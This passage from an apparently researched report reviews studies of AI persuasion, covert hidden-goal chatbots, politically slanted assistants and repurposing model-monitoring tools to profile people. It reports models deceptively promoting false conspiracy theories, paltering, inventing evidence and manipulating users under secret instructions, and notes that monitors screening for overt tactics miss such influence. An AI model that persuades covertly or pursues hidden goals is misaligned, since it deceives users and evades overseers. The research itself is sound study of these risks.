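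In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again. Among the people who answered, the AI's effect on policy opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. When the researchers offered the donation group a new £1 about four and a half months after the conversation, they detected no difference between those who had talked with AI and those who had talked with a canvasser.

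A lasting effect of 1.9 points from one short conversation isn't trivial, and it is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers. But it is about a seventh of the effect that would be measured immediately after the conversation. A campaign that talked to voters the day before an election would get close to the immediate effect, but much less if it talked to them months earlier.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

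The conspiracy experiments grew out of *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, Science, 2024), the study with 2,190 participants mentioned earlier. That study left open whether models persuade people because their claims are true.

Costello and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the claim that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. A model then argued for or against it. A separate check found that 91% of the theories were false. The table gives the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

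| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to argue truthfully | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, the model was not consistently more persuasive when it argued for the truth than when it promoted a theory. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, since standard GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. Participants rated the model's arguments as stronger when it was promoting a theory. However, large changes in belief were more common among people who heard the case against their theory. In the first experiment, 16% of them moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

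Instructing the model to use only accurate arguments cut the promoting effect by about 60% and left the debunking effect almost intact. In about 15% of conversations, the model did not argue for the theory, and belief fell sharply. In the rest it did, with about 64% of the former effect. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop in the promoting effect largely to the first group, but by their figures those conversations account for only about three points of the seven-point drop.

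Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguments for a theory raised belief by 5 points under the instruction and by more than 10 without it. A model can choose suggestive facts and leave out the context, a practice known as paltering. A fact-checker who examines one statement at a time will miss this.

Unlike the other models, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory the researchers told it to promote, even though they allowed it to invent evidence, and belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points. This result and the effect of the truthfulness instruction suggest that developers can give accuracy an advantage it doesn't have by default.

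After the first experiment, participants had a second conversation that rebutted the model's false claims, and they ended up believing their theory 5.8 points less than they had at the start. This correction came immediately, from researchers who admitted the deception, and few people who are misled in ordinary life get one. In the final experiment, participants also wrote a social media post and said how likely they were to share it. Debunking changed these posts a great deal but promotion had little effect on them, so people seem more cautious about repeating a dubious claim than about believing it.

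### Tests of manipulation

A change of opinion doesn't show how the model produced it, so Akbulut and colleagues measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from how often people change their minds. Google DeepMind used some of the results in its safety assessment of Gemini 3 Pro.

The study had 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. They considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds, or a choice between two food supplements. One group read cards that favoured one side, and the others talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting that side. In some of these conversations, the researchers also told the model to use tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the rest, they told it not to deceive or invent facts.

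The table shows what percentage of the participants who initially opposed the promoted side switched to it. The percentages come from the study's raw counts.

| Topic | Cards | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Food supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On public policy, instructing the model to manipulate people raised the share of its replies with a manipulative tactic from 8.8% to 30.3%, but did not significantly change how many people switched sides. Appeals to fear and guilt were more common in conversations where people did not change their minds. This is only a correlation, and the model may have turned to such appeals when it was failing to persuade. On supplements, the model outperformed the cards only when instructed to manipulate.

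Behaviour mostly changed less than belief. After talking with the model, about 61% of people put some of a small bonus into their chosen investment strategy, compared with 52% of those who read the cards. Conversations did not significantly affect whether people gave up part of a bonus for a political cause or a trial of a supplement. Results in India differed from those in the UK and the US on most measures, so a test in one country may not predict results well in another.

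Sabour and colleagues designed their experiment so that a change of mind would be bad for the person. They gave 233 participants imaginary problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with a quarrel with a friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. A GPT-4o chatbot either tried to help or secretly promoted a harmful option. In one version of the experiment's secret promotion, the chatbot also had a list of psychological tactics.

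With the helpful chatbot, participants switched to a harmful option in 28.3% of financial decisions and 12.8% of emotional ones. With the secret promoter, they switched in 61.4% of financial decisions and 42.3% of emotional ones. (The financial figures are from the results table, where the rows add up, and differ slightly from those in the abstract.) The list of tactics made almost no difference to these rates. More than three-quarters of participants found the manipulative chatbots helpful.

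Each group had only about 40 people, and the analysis treats each person's three decisions as if they came from three different people. That overstates the certainty, but the gaps between groups are wide enough to hold up even if each person's three decisions carried no more information than one. A bigger weakness is that participants weren't spending their own money or quarrelling with their own friends. The products had no brand names, and participants could not look for advice elsewhere, so they had little to rely on except the chatbot.

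In both studies, a model with a hidden goal could be effective without special tactics. A developer who monitors a model by screening its replies for threats and guilt trips could therefore miss most of its influence.

### Eight weeks with a hidden goal

In all these trials, the researchers made sure the conversation took place. Velez and colleagues wanted to know what would happen if a company secretly changed a chatbot's instructions while people were using it for their own purposes. They built a chatbot service with web search and voice, and invited nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to try it. Participants consented and knew they might see persuasive content, unlike the Reddit users on whom University of Zurich researchers secretly tested AI-written comments.

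Participants spent four weeks getting used to the service, and then the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their own view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. The chatbot was told to do this at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where the subject fitted naturally. Another 1,106 people used the ordinary chatbot. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of the final survey. Everyone received $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

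The researchers tried to make persuasion easy by choosing basic income, a subject that few Americans have firm views on and that fits into conversations about work or money. In a separate survey experiment, the two models behind the chatbot, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, had shifted opinions on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations.

The hidden instruction moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction (95% confidence interval from almost exactly zero to 0.069), compared with 0.36 for one open conversation. In a hypothetical vote on a $1,500 monthly payment, the hidden instruction would have shifted the result by about 1 percentage point, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the open conversation by 21 points.

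### Why one conversation did more than eight weeks

Part of the answer is that the hidden arguments did not reach everyone. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to the service, which raised the share to 60% by the end. The average effect on a group is

$$\text{average effect} = \text{share reached} \times \text{effect on those reached}$$

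if the instruction affected only the people it reached. It raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on those people. Reaching everyone would therefore have only doubled the result, and it would still have been a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

The rest of the gap arose among people who did hear the arguments. In a typical conversation where the hidden instruction took effect, the sentences about basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The arguments against basic income often began by conceding its benefits. Hearing more of these short mentions didn't seem to shift opinions further. The researchers used participants' earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings. The top third had an average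 of 1.87 persuasive conversations and the bottom third 0.78, but the top third's opinions moved no more than the bottom third's.

Timing probably matters too. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect as soon as it ended, whereas many people in the other group had last heard an argument days or weeks before. Among people who had given the chatbot an opening in the 24 hours before the survey, the hidden instruction's effect was 0.099, although these people may have differed from the rest in other ways. In the 2025 political study, about 40% of the effect remained after a month. If the open conversation's effect faded at that rate, it would drop from 0.36 to about 0.14, or from five times to twice the effect on those the hidden arguments reached. The researchers had planned a later survey that could have checked this, but they cancelled it because the first effect was so small.

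Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because these experiments measure the effect of persuasive conversations but not how rarely they begin. They want future evaluations to measure how often persuasive content reaches people. A smaller test of theirs supports the idea that the setting matters. During the first four weeks, they paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly instructed to praise it. These conversations moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

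A company could make its chatbot argue more forcefully, but users might notice. Even with the mild instruction, participants were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. They didn't use it significantly less during the study, when they were being paid. The researchers also generated more forceful replies to the same messages and scored both versions with an open-source reward model trained on human preferences. The mild replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher. Ordinary preference training might therefore discourage chatbots from blatant persuasion, at least when users haven't asked about the subject.

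The experiment tested one way of using a chatbot for influence, which was to put a hidden instruction in its system prompt. Before the trial, the researchers automatically optimised the instruction for how often and how naturally the subject came up, not for whether anyone changed their mind. They also didn't train the models to persuade. The result is therefore good evidence about a company that quietly edits a system prompt, but weaker evidence about one that repeatedly measures its users' opinions and adjusts the model in response.

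### The argument about missing evidence

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that the best models are superhuman persuaders in studies but argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside them. If every political campaign and intelligence agency has access to such a technology, its effects should be visible by now. The essay's explanation, given in its subtitle, is that "AIs can out-debate you, but they can't make you listen". Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues more cautiously that turning persuasive ability into real influence may be harder than having it.

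What we can conclude from the lack of visible effects depends on how large an effect must be to be detectable. With thousands of participants and a control group, Velez and colleagues could only just distinguish their effect from zero. An election has no control group, so nobody could separate a one-point shift from everything else that moves votes. The lack of visible effects is therefore good evidence that AI is not moving large parts of the electorate by 20 points, but almost no evidence about shifts of a point or two, which can decide a close election.

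Some uses, such as campaigns texting voters, also avoid the obstacle the stealth chatbot faced, because the campaign chooses the subject and needs only a reply. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that American campaigns are experimenting with AI texting to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. The contest with debaters is more relevant here, since it also used text conversations about a set topic. But that study paid participants to stay for the conversation, whereas voters can ignore a text.

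Covert influence operations are harder to assess. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports, including one Anthropic published in September 2026, that such operations now use AI to hold two-way conversations with the public. Evidence that an operation exists does not establish how many people answered or changed their minds. The researchers expect reach to limit these operations, because platforms check accounts and people have little attention to spare. They add that digital content varies far more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is.

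Campaigns can also try to influence the chatbots that voters already use. Jordan Haines of Run for Something, an organisation that encourages liberal-leaning candidates, told Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them. Haines leads a team that built a system to do this, so the estimate is not neutral. Velez and colleagues did not test this route, but they think biased sources could have a larger effect than their hidden instruction did.

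Better training might make hidden persuasion stronger, but probably not by enough to close the gap. Even if it doubled the effect of every mention, the field experiment's result would rise only from 0.034 to about 0.07. The reward model in the 2025 study also helped commercial models far less than it helped a small open one. To close the gap, the number and length of the conversations would have to change too.

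That could happen without any new technique, because people are starting to ask chatbots political questions. About half of American adults use chatbots, and 42% of users search for information with them, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). Requests for a voting recommendation are still rare, at least in conversations with Claude. But a person who makes one has raised the subject and wants a full answer, so the chatbot can discuss it at length without waiting for an opening.

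## Aligning an assistant to slant what its users read

A chatbot's developer can use ordinary alignment methods, through training or instructions, to slant what it tells voters about a candidate. This is much easier than optimising the chatbot for persuasion, because the developer only has to check the model's output, not whether it changes what voters think.

### Where a slant can enter

Ball and Hackemann group alignment methods by the stage at which they act: choosing the training data, tuning the trained model, or running the finished one. The table applies their ratings to six methods.

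| Method | Access needed | Computing cost | How lasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | The whole training pipeline | Very high | Fundamental |
| Preference tuning with chosen raters | Model weights | Moderate to high | Persistent, but further training can remove it |
| Written principles | Model weights | Moderate to high | Same |
| Refusal sets | Model weights | Moderate to high | Same |
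| System prompt | The running service | Negligible | Only while it is in place |
| Output filter | The running service | Up to moderate | Only while it is in place |

Developers already filter training data to remove adult websites, personal details and junk. A simple filter matches keywords or blocks whole sites, which is enough to remove most mentions of a person or an event. Removing something more abstract, such as a viewpoint, takes a trained classifier. Filtering is the most thorough method, because a model can't repeat a fact that was missing from its training data unless someone supplies it later. It is also the slowest, because a new filter has no effect until the developer trains the model again.

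With preference tuning, a developer can recruit raters who share a political view, or instruct raters to favour one, and the reward model will learn their preferences. Written principles don't require recruiting raters. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI and OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment, the model learns from a document of rules, so a developer can start changing its behaviour by editing the document. A developer can also use a refusal set, which is a collection of prompts that the model must learn to decline. These methods all change the weights, but the model usually retains the knowledge it has learned to withhold, and a jailbreak can sometimes extract it.

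A system prompt takes effect immediately and needs little expertise. An output filter is a separate program that checks replies and blocks some of them. Ball and Hackemann recount how Financial Times journalists watched the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. Users who see this at least learn that something is missing, which they wouldn't learn from an answer the developer had slanted through tuning.

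### China's rules and test questions

China has the best-documented system for controlling what chatbots tell people. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes it as an extension of the country's internet censorship, in which companies remove the content and the state checks the companies. Rules in force since August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". The rules also prohibit content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Before launching a service that could sway public opinion, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In 2024, 238 services completed this registration.

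The checks look a lot like a safety evaluation. According to a 2024 Wall Street Journal article that Ball and Hackemann cite, the regulator requires companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions that test whether a model's answers are safe. Companies also need 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must decline, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

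In April 2025 China's State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration issued *Cybersecurity Technology*, a national standard for generative AI that took effect that November. According to a summary by Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance website, a company needs a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse. In testing, the model must refuse at least 95% of 300 questions and give acceptable answers to at least 90% of 1,000 others. These minimums are far below the numbers in the newspaper report, so the regulator may require more in practice than the standard does. The summary also lists a "non-refusal rate", which suggests that a model can't pass by refusing everything.

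China's safety documents for generative AI cover both protection and censorship. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes an earlier technical document that names more than 30 risks. Some are familiar everywhere, such as algorithmic bias and leaks of personal information. The document also gives guidance on how to answer questions about China's political system and history.

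The regulator also intervenes in how companies build their models. In a campaign from April to July 2025, it reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that two other companies had become better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content. People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, has also developed a "mainstream values corpus" for Chinese developers to train their models on.

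### What Chinese models answer

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five American models refused more than 2.8% of the time.

About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were also completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. Weak models often invent biographies, so that example alone doesn't prove censorship. Other replies are harder to explain by a lack of knowledge. When asked about internet censorship, one model did not mention censorship and wrote that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law".

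Some of the difference could come from the training text, since decades of censorship have removed much from the Chinese internet. But this is probably not the main cause, because switching to English reduced the Chinese models' refusals by much less than the gap between Chinese and American models. The Chinese models also refused far less often on 30 less sensitive questions, so they weren't simply bad at answering. ChatGLM refused least, which may be because the version in the study predates the 2023 rules, although its academic origins might also explain the result. Pan and Xu stress that their comparison cannot establish that regulation caused the refusals, but the regulator's own account of what it made companies change strongly supports that explanation.

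Counting an assistant's refusals misses slanted answers, which are harder to detect because every sentence in them can be true. For example, *DeepSeek for healthcare* reports that when researchers asked DeepSeek about the Chinese government's past failings in public health, it replied that it was important to focus on "positive achievements".

China also bans some models outright. It began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, and the ban makes alignment more effective because people inside the country have fewer other answers to compare with. Alignment can also affect users outside China, where the ban doesn't apply, because companies abroad build products on Chinese models and may pass on refusals they don't know about. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, it declined, possibly because of nearby inscriptions praising Mao Zedong.

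### Slant from the training data

A government can also slant models it doesn't regulate. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, for long passages shared with news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of the copied text in the dataset.

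To test the effect of such text, Waight and colleagues further trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on scripted news. After training on 6,400 articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were, almost 80% of the time, more favourable to China's government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects and dates had a weaker effect, so the scripted wording seems to matter as well as the topic.

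Commercial models behave as this experiment would lead one to expect. Research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English, translated to hide the original language. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, but only about half the time on questions that weren't about China. Across 37 countries that each have a language spoken mainly there, models' answers in the local language were more favourable to the government where the press was less free. This result is a correlation, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly what the commercial models were trained on. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic probably didn't choose this slant.

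That supports another objection, that every model favours some values, so singling out certain developers is arbitrary. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* found that models' ratings of political figures divide by region much as they do by language. Models intended to be neutral can also favour some values. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) used a chatbot as a neutral control. It declined to take a position on 76% of the statements in a political test, but on some topics it moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction.

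### What counts as misuse, and the case of Grok

Ball and Hackemann count a use of alignment as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression and access to information. They also count a use as misuse if it serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see the decision nor do anything about it. They don't define misuse as a departure from total neutrality because they accept that total neutrality can't be achieved. China's political refusal sets clearly violate the right of access to information, but Elon Musk's changes to Grok are harder to classify.

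Musk publicly said he would "fix" answers he disagreed with, on subjects such as left-wing violence and non-binary genders, and Grok's tone soon shifted. In May 2025, Grok began promoting claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. Ball and Hackemann call this a purposeful realignment, while the headline of a New York Times article they cite attributes it to a change by an employee. That July, Grok's developer, xAI, instructed it to be more "politically incorrect", and Grok then wrote antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and denied Holocaust death tolls. The instruction was easy to write, but it applied to every subject and didn't specify which taboos Grok should break.

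The announced changes don't clearly meet either part of the definition. Grok's users could read other views elsewhere, so it is hard to argue that anyone lost access to information. Musk is powerful, but he had told users what was coming and they could leave, much as readers can when a newspaper's owner changes its politics. The South African episode fits the definition better, because users had no notice of it and found out only because the answers were so odd. The definition therefore depends more on disclosure than on political content, and it would apply more easily to an unannounced version of Musk's project, done skilfully enough to go unnoticed, than to the one he announced. But even the announced changes were only partly visible, because a general announcement does not tell readers which answers the owner has changed.

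### Pressure from elected governments

In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Ball and Hackemann treat it as part of growing pressure on companies to fit their models to the president's agenda, for instance by removing instructions about diversity, equity and inclusion. Its supporters see it as removing a slant, and some evidence supports them. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) cites early research showing that models tend to lean left on American political issues. Prominent Democrats have raised a different worry, which research also supports, that models reproduce biases against social groups, so what one side considers a correction can look like a slant to the other.

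The order concerns the government's own use of AI, but it could affect everyone if companies decide that separate versions are too expensive. Ball and Hackemann make this argument about strict regulation in general, saying that a developer may apply the most restrictive customer's rules to all its users.

Courts in the United States might not stop every serious abuse. The Constitution would probably prevent the government from dictating what chatbots tell the public, but the First Amendment, which guarantees free speech, may protect a company that slants its own chatbot.

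### Writing with a biased assistant

The first evidence that slanted assistants change their users' views came from autocomplete. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest saw suggestions from GPT-3, which had a hidden prompt to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. The model tended to drift towards the writer's own opinion, so the researchers inserted a reminder before the writer's latest sentence each time. They also tried fine-tuning, which produced the intended opinion less consistently than prompting.

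People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue the side its suggestions supported. The effect was largest among the fastest writers, who may have accepted suggestions just to finish sooner, but it was also present among people who spent four to six minutes on the task. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Opinions shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and by 0.19 in the opposite direction with the critical one, so merely having an assistant can't explain the result.

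Members of the same team published two further experiments in Science Advances in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that in the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Those whose assistant favoured the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to that position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. On the 0 to 100 scale used in persuasion studies, that would be about 12 points, similar to the effect of a conversation with a model that openly argues a case.

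Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions moved less than those of people who got the same arguments through autocomplete. A list of arguments is essentially a leaflet, so this comparison helps show whether biased autocomplete is a new tool or an old one.

Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggestions. This group was self-selected. In the 2023 study, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions. If the same was true here, this group started out further from the assistant's view, which makes the shift more impressive. The researchers don't know why it occurs. People may infer what they think from what they have just written, or the assistant's arguments may come to mind more easily.

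### Asking a biased chatbot for advice

Chatbot users ask for information instead of receiving suggestions. Fisher and colleagues gave 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats a version of GPT-3.5 with a hidden instruction that made it liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants used it to learn about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, which conservatives tend to support, and a 1900 wildlife law, which liberals tend to support. They sent an average of five messages.

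On topics that conservatives tend to support, Democrats who talked with the conservative model had about 2.7 times the odds of a larger move to the right compared with those who talked with the neutral model. The liberal model cut those odds by more than half. Republicans also moved left with the liberal model, but the conservative model had no significant effect on them, perhaps because they already agreed with it. On topics that liberals tend to support, the conservative model roughly quadrupled the odds of a larger move to the right for both parties, while the liberal model had no more effect than the neutral one.

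In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans. They proposed a budget, read the chatbot's feedback and could then revise the budget. Between their first and final proposals, Democrats who used the conservative model moved about 8 percentage points of the budget from education and welfare to public safety and veterans, and Republicans who used the liberal model moved about as much the other way. In each of these groups, the shifts in two of the four categories were statistically significant when compared with those of people who used the neutral model.

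The biased models differed from the neutral one in what they emphasised, with the conservative model writing more about security and the liberal one more about fairness. Their persuasion techniques were not noticeably different from the neutral model's.

All these studies measured opinions soon after the task, on subjects where many people had no firm view, and the researchers made sure the subject came up. The eight-week field experiment suggests that a slant has much less effect when the subject comes up only occasionally.

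### Warnings, and the freedom to switch

Most users don't notice a slant, which they might otherwise discount or avoid by choosing another assistant. In the 2023 writing study, only 10% of people whose assistant agreed with them thought its suggestions were unbalanced, as did 30% of those whose assistant disagreed with them. In the later experiments, three-quarters of the people who received biased suggestions found them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News Explores' *Sneaky*.

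Recognising a chatbot's bias may not protect users much. About 54% of the people who used a biased chatbot in Fisher and colleagues' study recognised the bias, and it seemed to influence them as much as it influenced those who didn't, though the study was too small to rule out a modest difference. People who said they knew more than average about AI were less affected in one comparison and only marginally less affected in two others. This is weak evidence for the researchers' hope that education will protect users.

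The second Science Advances experiment tested warnings. Its 1,097 participants had given their opinions weeks earlier on subjects such as the death penalty and fracking. Some learned that the assistant was biased before they wrote, and others learned right after. According to Dolan, neither message reduced the shift in opinions.

DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a more pointed warning made ChatGPT less persuasive but did not cancel its effect. They had ChatGPT try to talk 2,144 Americans out of economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Other participants first read that the model's training data favoured the opposing party, next to a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with one of that party's politicians. Their agreement fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. The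 warned participants also wrote more and argued more.

The warning may have worked because it named a political opponent, or because people can argue with a chatbot but not with half-finished sentences. Most of the effect remained despite the warning. The warning also worked against a model instructed to be truthful and to defend the consensus among economists, so a politician could use the same message to make people distrust an accurate assistant.

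This weakens the argument that competition will solve the problem. Ball and Hackemann themselves want many competing models because they think diversity is the closest anyone will get to neutrality. But people who think a slanted assistant is balanced have no reason to look for another. Those who do look may find that the alternatives are slanted too, as the models from OpenAI and Anthropic were when Waight and colleagues asked them about China in Chinese.

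## Monitoring what people think

A developer who slants an assistant can check the slant by reading what the model writes, but has to monitor the assistant's users to find out what they think. The tools that AI companies built to monitor their models can be used on people with few changes. These tools can track the common opinions of a large population fairly well. They are much worse at identifying the few people who hold a rare opinion, which is what some governments want to use them for.

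### One pipeline for models and people

A company monitors a model by collecting transcripts of its work, having a language model classify each one, grouping similar cases and sending the worrying ones to a human reviewer. OpenAI's monitor for its coding agents follows most of these steps. The UK AI Security Institute publishes open-source software for similar work. Its Transect tool helps evaluators follow an agent's work, decide what to investigate closely and check their interpretation against the transcript.

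*Clio* (2024) describes how Anthropic groups conversations with Claude. A language model writes a short description of each conversation, such as the task the user wanted done. Another model turns the description into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the embeddings e₁ to eₙ into k groups by choosing k centres μ that make

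$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{j}\, \lVert e_i - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

as small as it can. Each conversation joins the group whose centre is nearest. A language model then summarises each group, and an analyst can start from a broad category such as writing assistance and work down to requests for help with a dark comedy. The analyst doesn't have to know in advance what to look for.

These methods work the same way whether an agent or a person wrote the text. An operator can replace the agent's transcripts with social media posts and ask "Does the author oppose the new dam?" instead of "Did the agent break a security rule?" Clio already monitors people in this sense, because users write one side of every conversation it processes.

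Older monitoring tools searched for keywords or used trained classifiers, which need many labelled examples for each question. A language model needs only a paragraph of instructions, so its main advantage is that an operator can change the target in an afternoon.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose one person in 1,000 holds the view a government is looking for, and its classifier is right 95% of the time, both about people who hold the view and about people who don't. Among a million people, 1,000 hold the view, and the classifier correctly flags 950 of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 999,000, which is 49,950 people, so fewer than 2% of the 50,900 people it flags hold the view.

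In general, if a share p of the population holds the view, and the classifier flags a share t of those who hold it and a share f of those who don't, then

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{t\,p}{t\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

When p is small, the result depends mostly on f. With the same p and t, at least half of the classifier's flags would be right only if it flagged no more than about one in 1,050 of the people who don't hold the view.

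Human reviewers can remove many of the errors, but at five minutes a case, 50,900 flags would take them more than 4,200 hours. The government could instead run a second classifier on the flagged people. If it were also 95% accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, about 27% of the remaining flags would be correct, and a third such check would raise that to 87%. In practice, repeated checks would help less than this because different language models often misclassify the same posts, such as sarcastic ones.

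Counting a group is easier than finding its members. If q is the share of the population that the classifier flags, the true share is

$$p = \frac{q - f}{t - f}$$

In the example q is 5.09%, and the formula gives exactly one in 1,000, even though nearly every flag is wrong. But this works only if the operator knows the error rates precisely. If f were really 4.9% and the operator assumed 5%, the estimate would be less than half the true figure. For a view that 40% of people hold, the same mistake would barely change the estimate. A classifier can therefore be good at tracking support for a tax or a war even if it is useless for finding dissidents.

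A wrong flag also does more harm when it targets a person. When OpenAI's monitor wrongly flags a coding session, a reviewer loses a few minutes. A person who is wrongly flagged may lose a job or a visa and, unlike a model, can't be reset. Flags on people are also harder to check. A reviewer can see which files an agent changed, but a post doesn't prove what its author believes, because people joke, quote their opponents and repeat what their friends expect to hear.

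These errors don't necessarily protect anyone, because a government that wants to frighten people out of speaking may not mind punishing some of the wrong people.

### Politics in posts about other things

*LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model can tell Republicans from Democrats by their ordinary writing. The researchers used arguments by 3,511 people who had stated their party on Debate.org and comments by about 2,000 Reddit users. Reddit users don't state a party, so the researchers chose people whose comments other members had upvoted in a conservative or a Democratic forum. They gave GPT-4o and a small Llama model one text at a time and asked each to guess the writer's party and rate its confidence from 1 to 5.

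The researchers scored the answers with F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses. Guessing scores 0.5 here, and a perfect classifier scores 1. On single texts, GPT-4o scored 0.647 for Debate.org and 0.624 for Reddit, while the best conventional classifiers trained for the task scored 0.612 and 0.579. GPT-4o was therefore only slightly better at reading one text, although it needed no special training or labelled examples.

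Most of the improvement came from combining a person's texts. One method scores each prediction y as 0 for a Democrat and 1 for a Republican, weights it by the model's confidence c, and rounds the average:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i c_i\, y_i}{\sum_i c_i}$$

Suppose a model labels someone's comments in three forums Democratic, each with a low confidence of 1, and their comments in a fourth Republican, with a high confidence of 5. A simple majority would make this person a Democrat, but weighting the labels by confidence gives a score of 5/8, which rounds to Republican. An even simpler method, counting only the texts with the highest confidence, usually worked best. With it, GPT-4o scored 0.799 on Reddit texts from nonpolitical forums, compared with 0.606 when it judged each text separately.

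Texts about religion, economics and health revealed more about a person's party than texts about sport or fashion. The models were also more confident when a text contained words that have become politically charged, such as "Tesla" or "Taylor Swift". Some discussions of other subjects included political remarks, but accuracy remained high when Lee and colleagues removed texts that might contain explicit politics.

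The samples made the task easier than it would be in ordinary life. Half the people were on each side, nobody was undecided, and the Reddit users were partisans popular enough to collect upvotes from their own side. Even so, 80% accuracy would be useful to a campaign, because where the parties are evenly matched, about 80% of the people the model classified as Republicans would be Republicans. The campaign could also ignore everyone the model was unsure about. But if a classifier were equally accurate at finding a view held by one person in 1,000, only 0.4% of the people it flagged would hold that view.

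### What a chatbot learns about its user

People often tell a chatbot more than they would post in public. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) tested whether models could describe participants' personalities and political views from their conversations, and the participants mostly rated the descriptions as accurate. The models did better on personality than on politics, and they declined to guess about politics far more often. The researchers suspect that everyday requests reveal less about politics.

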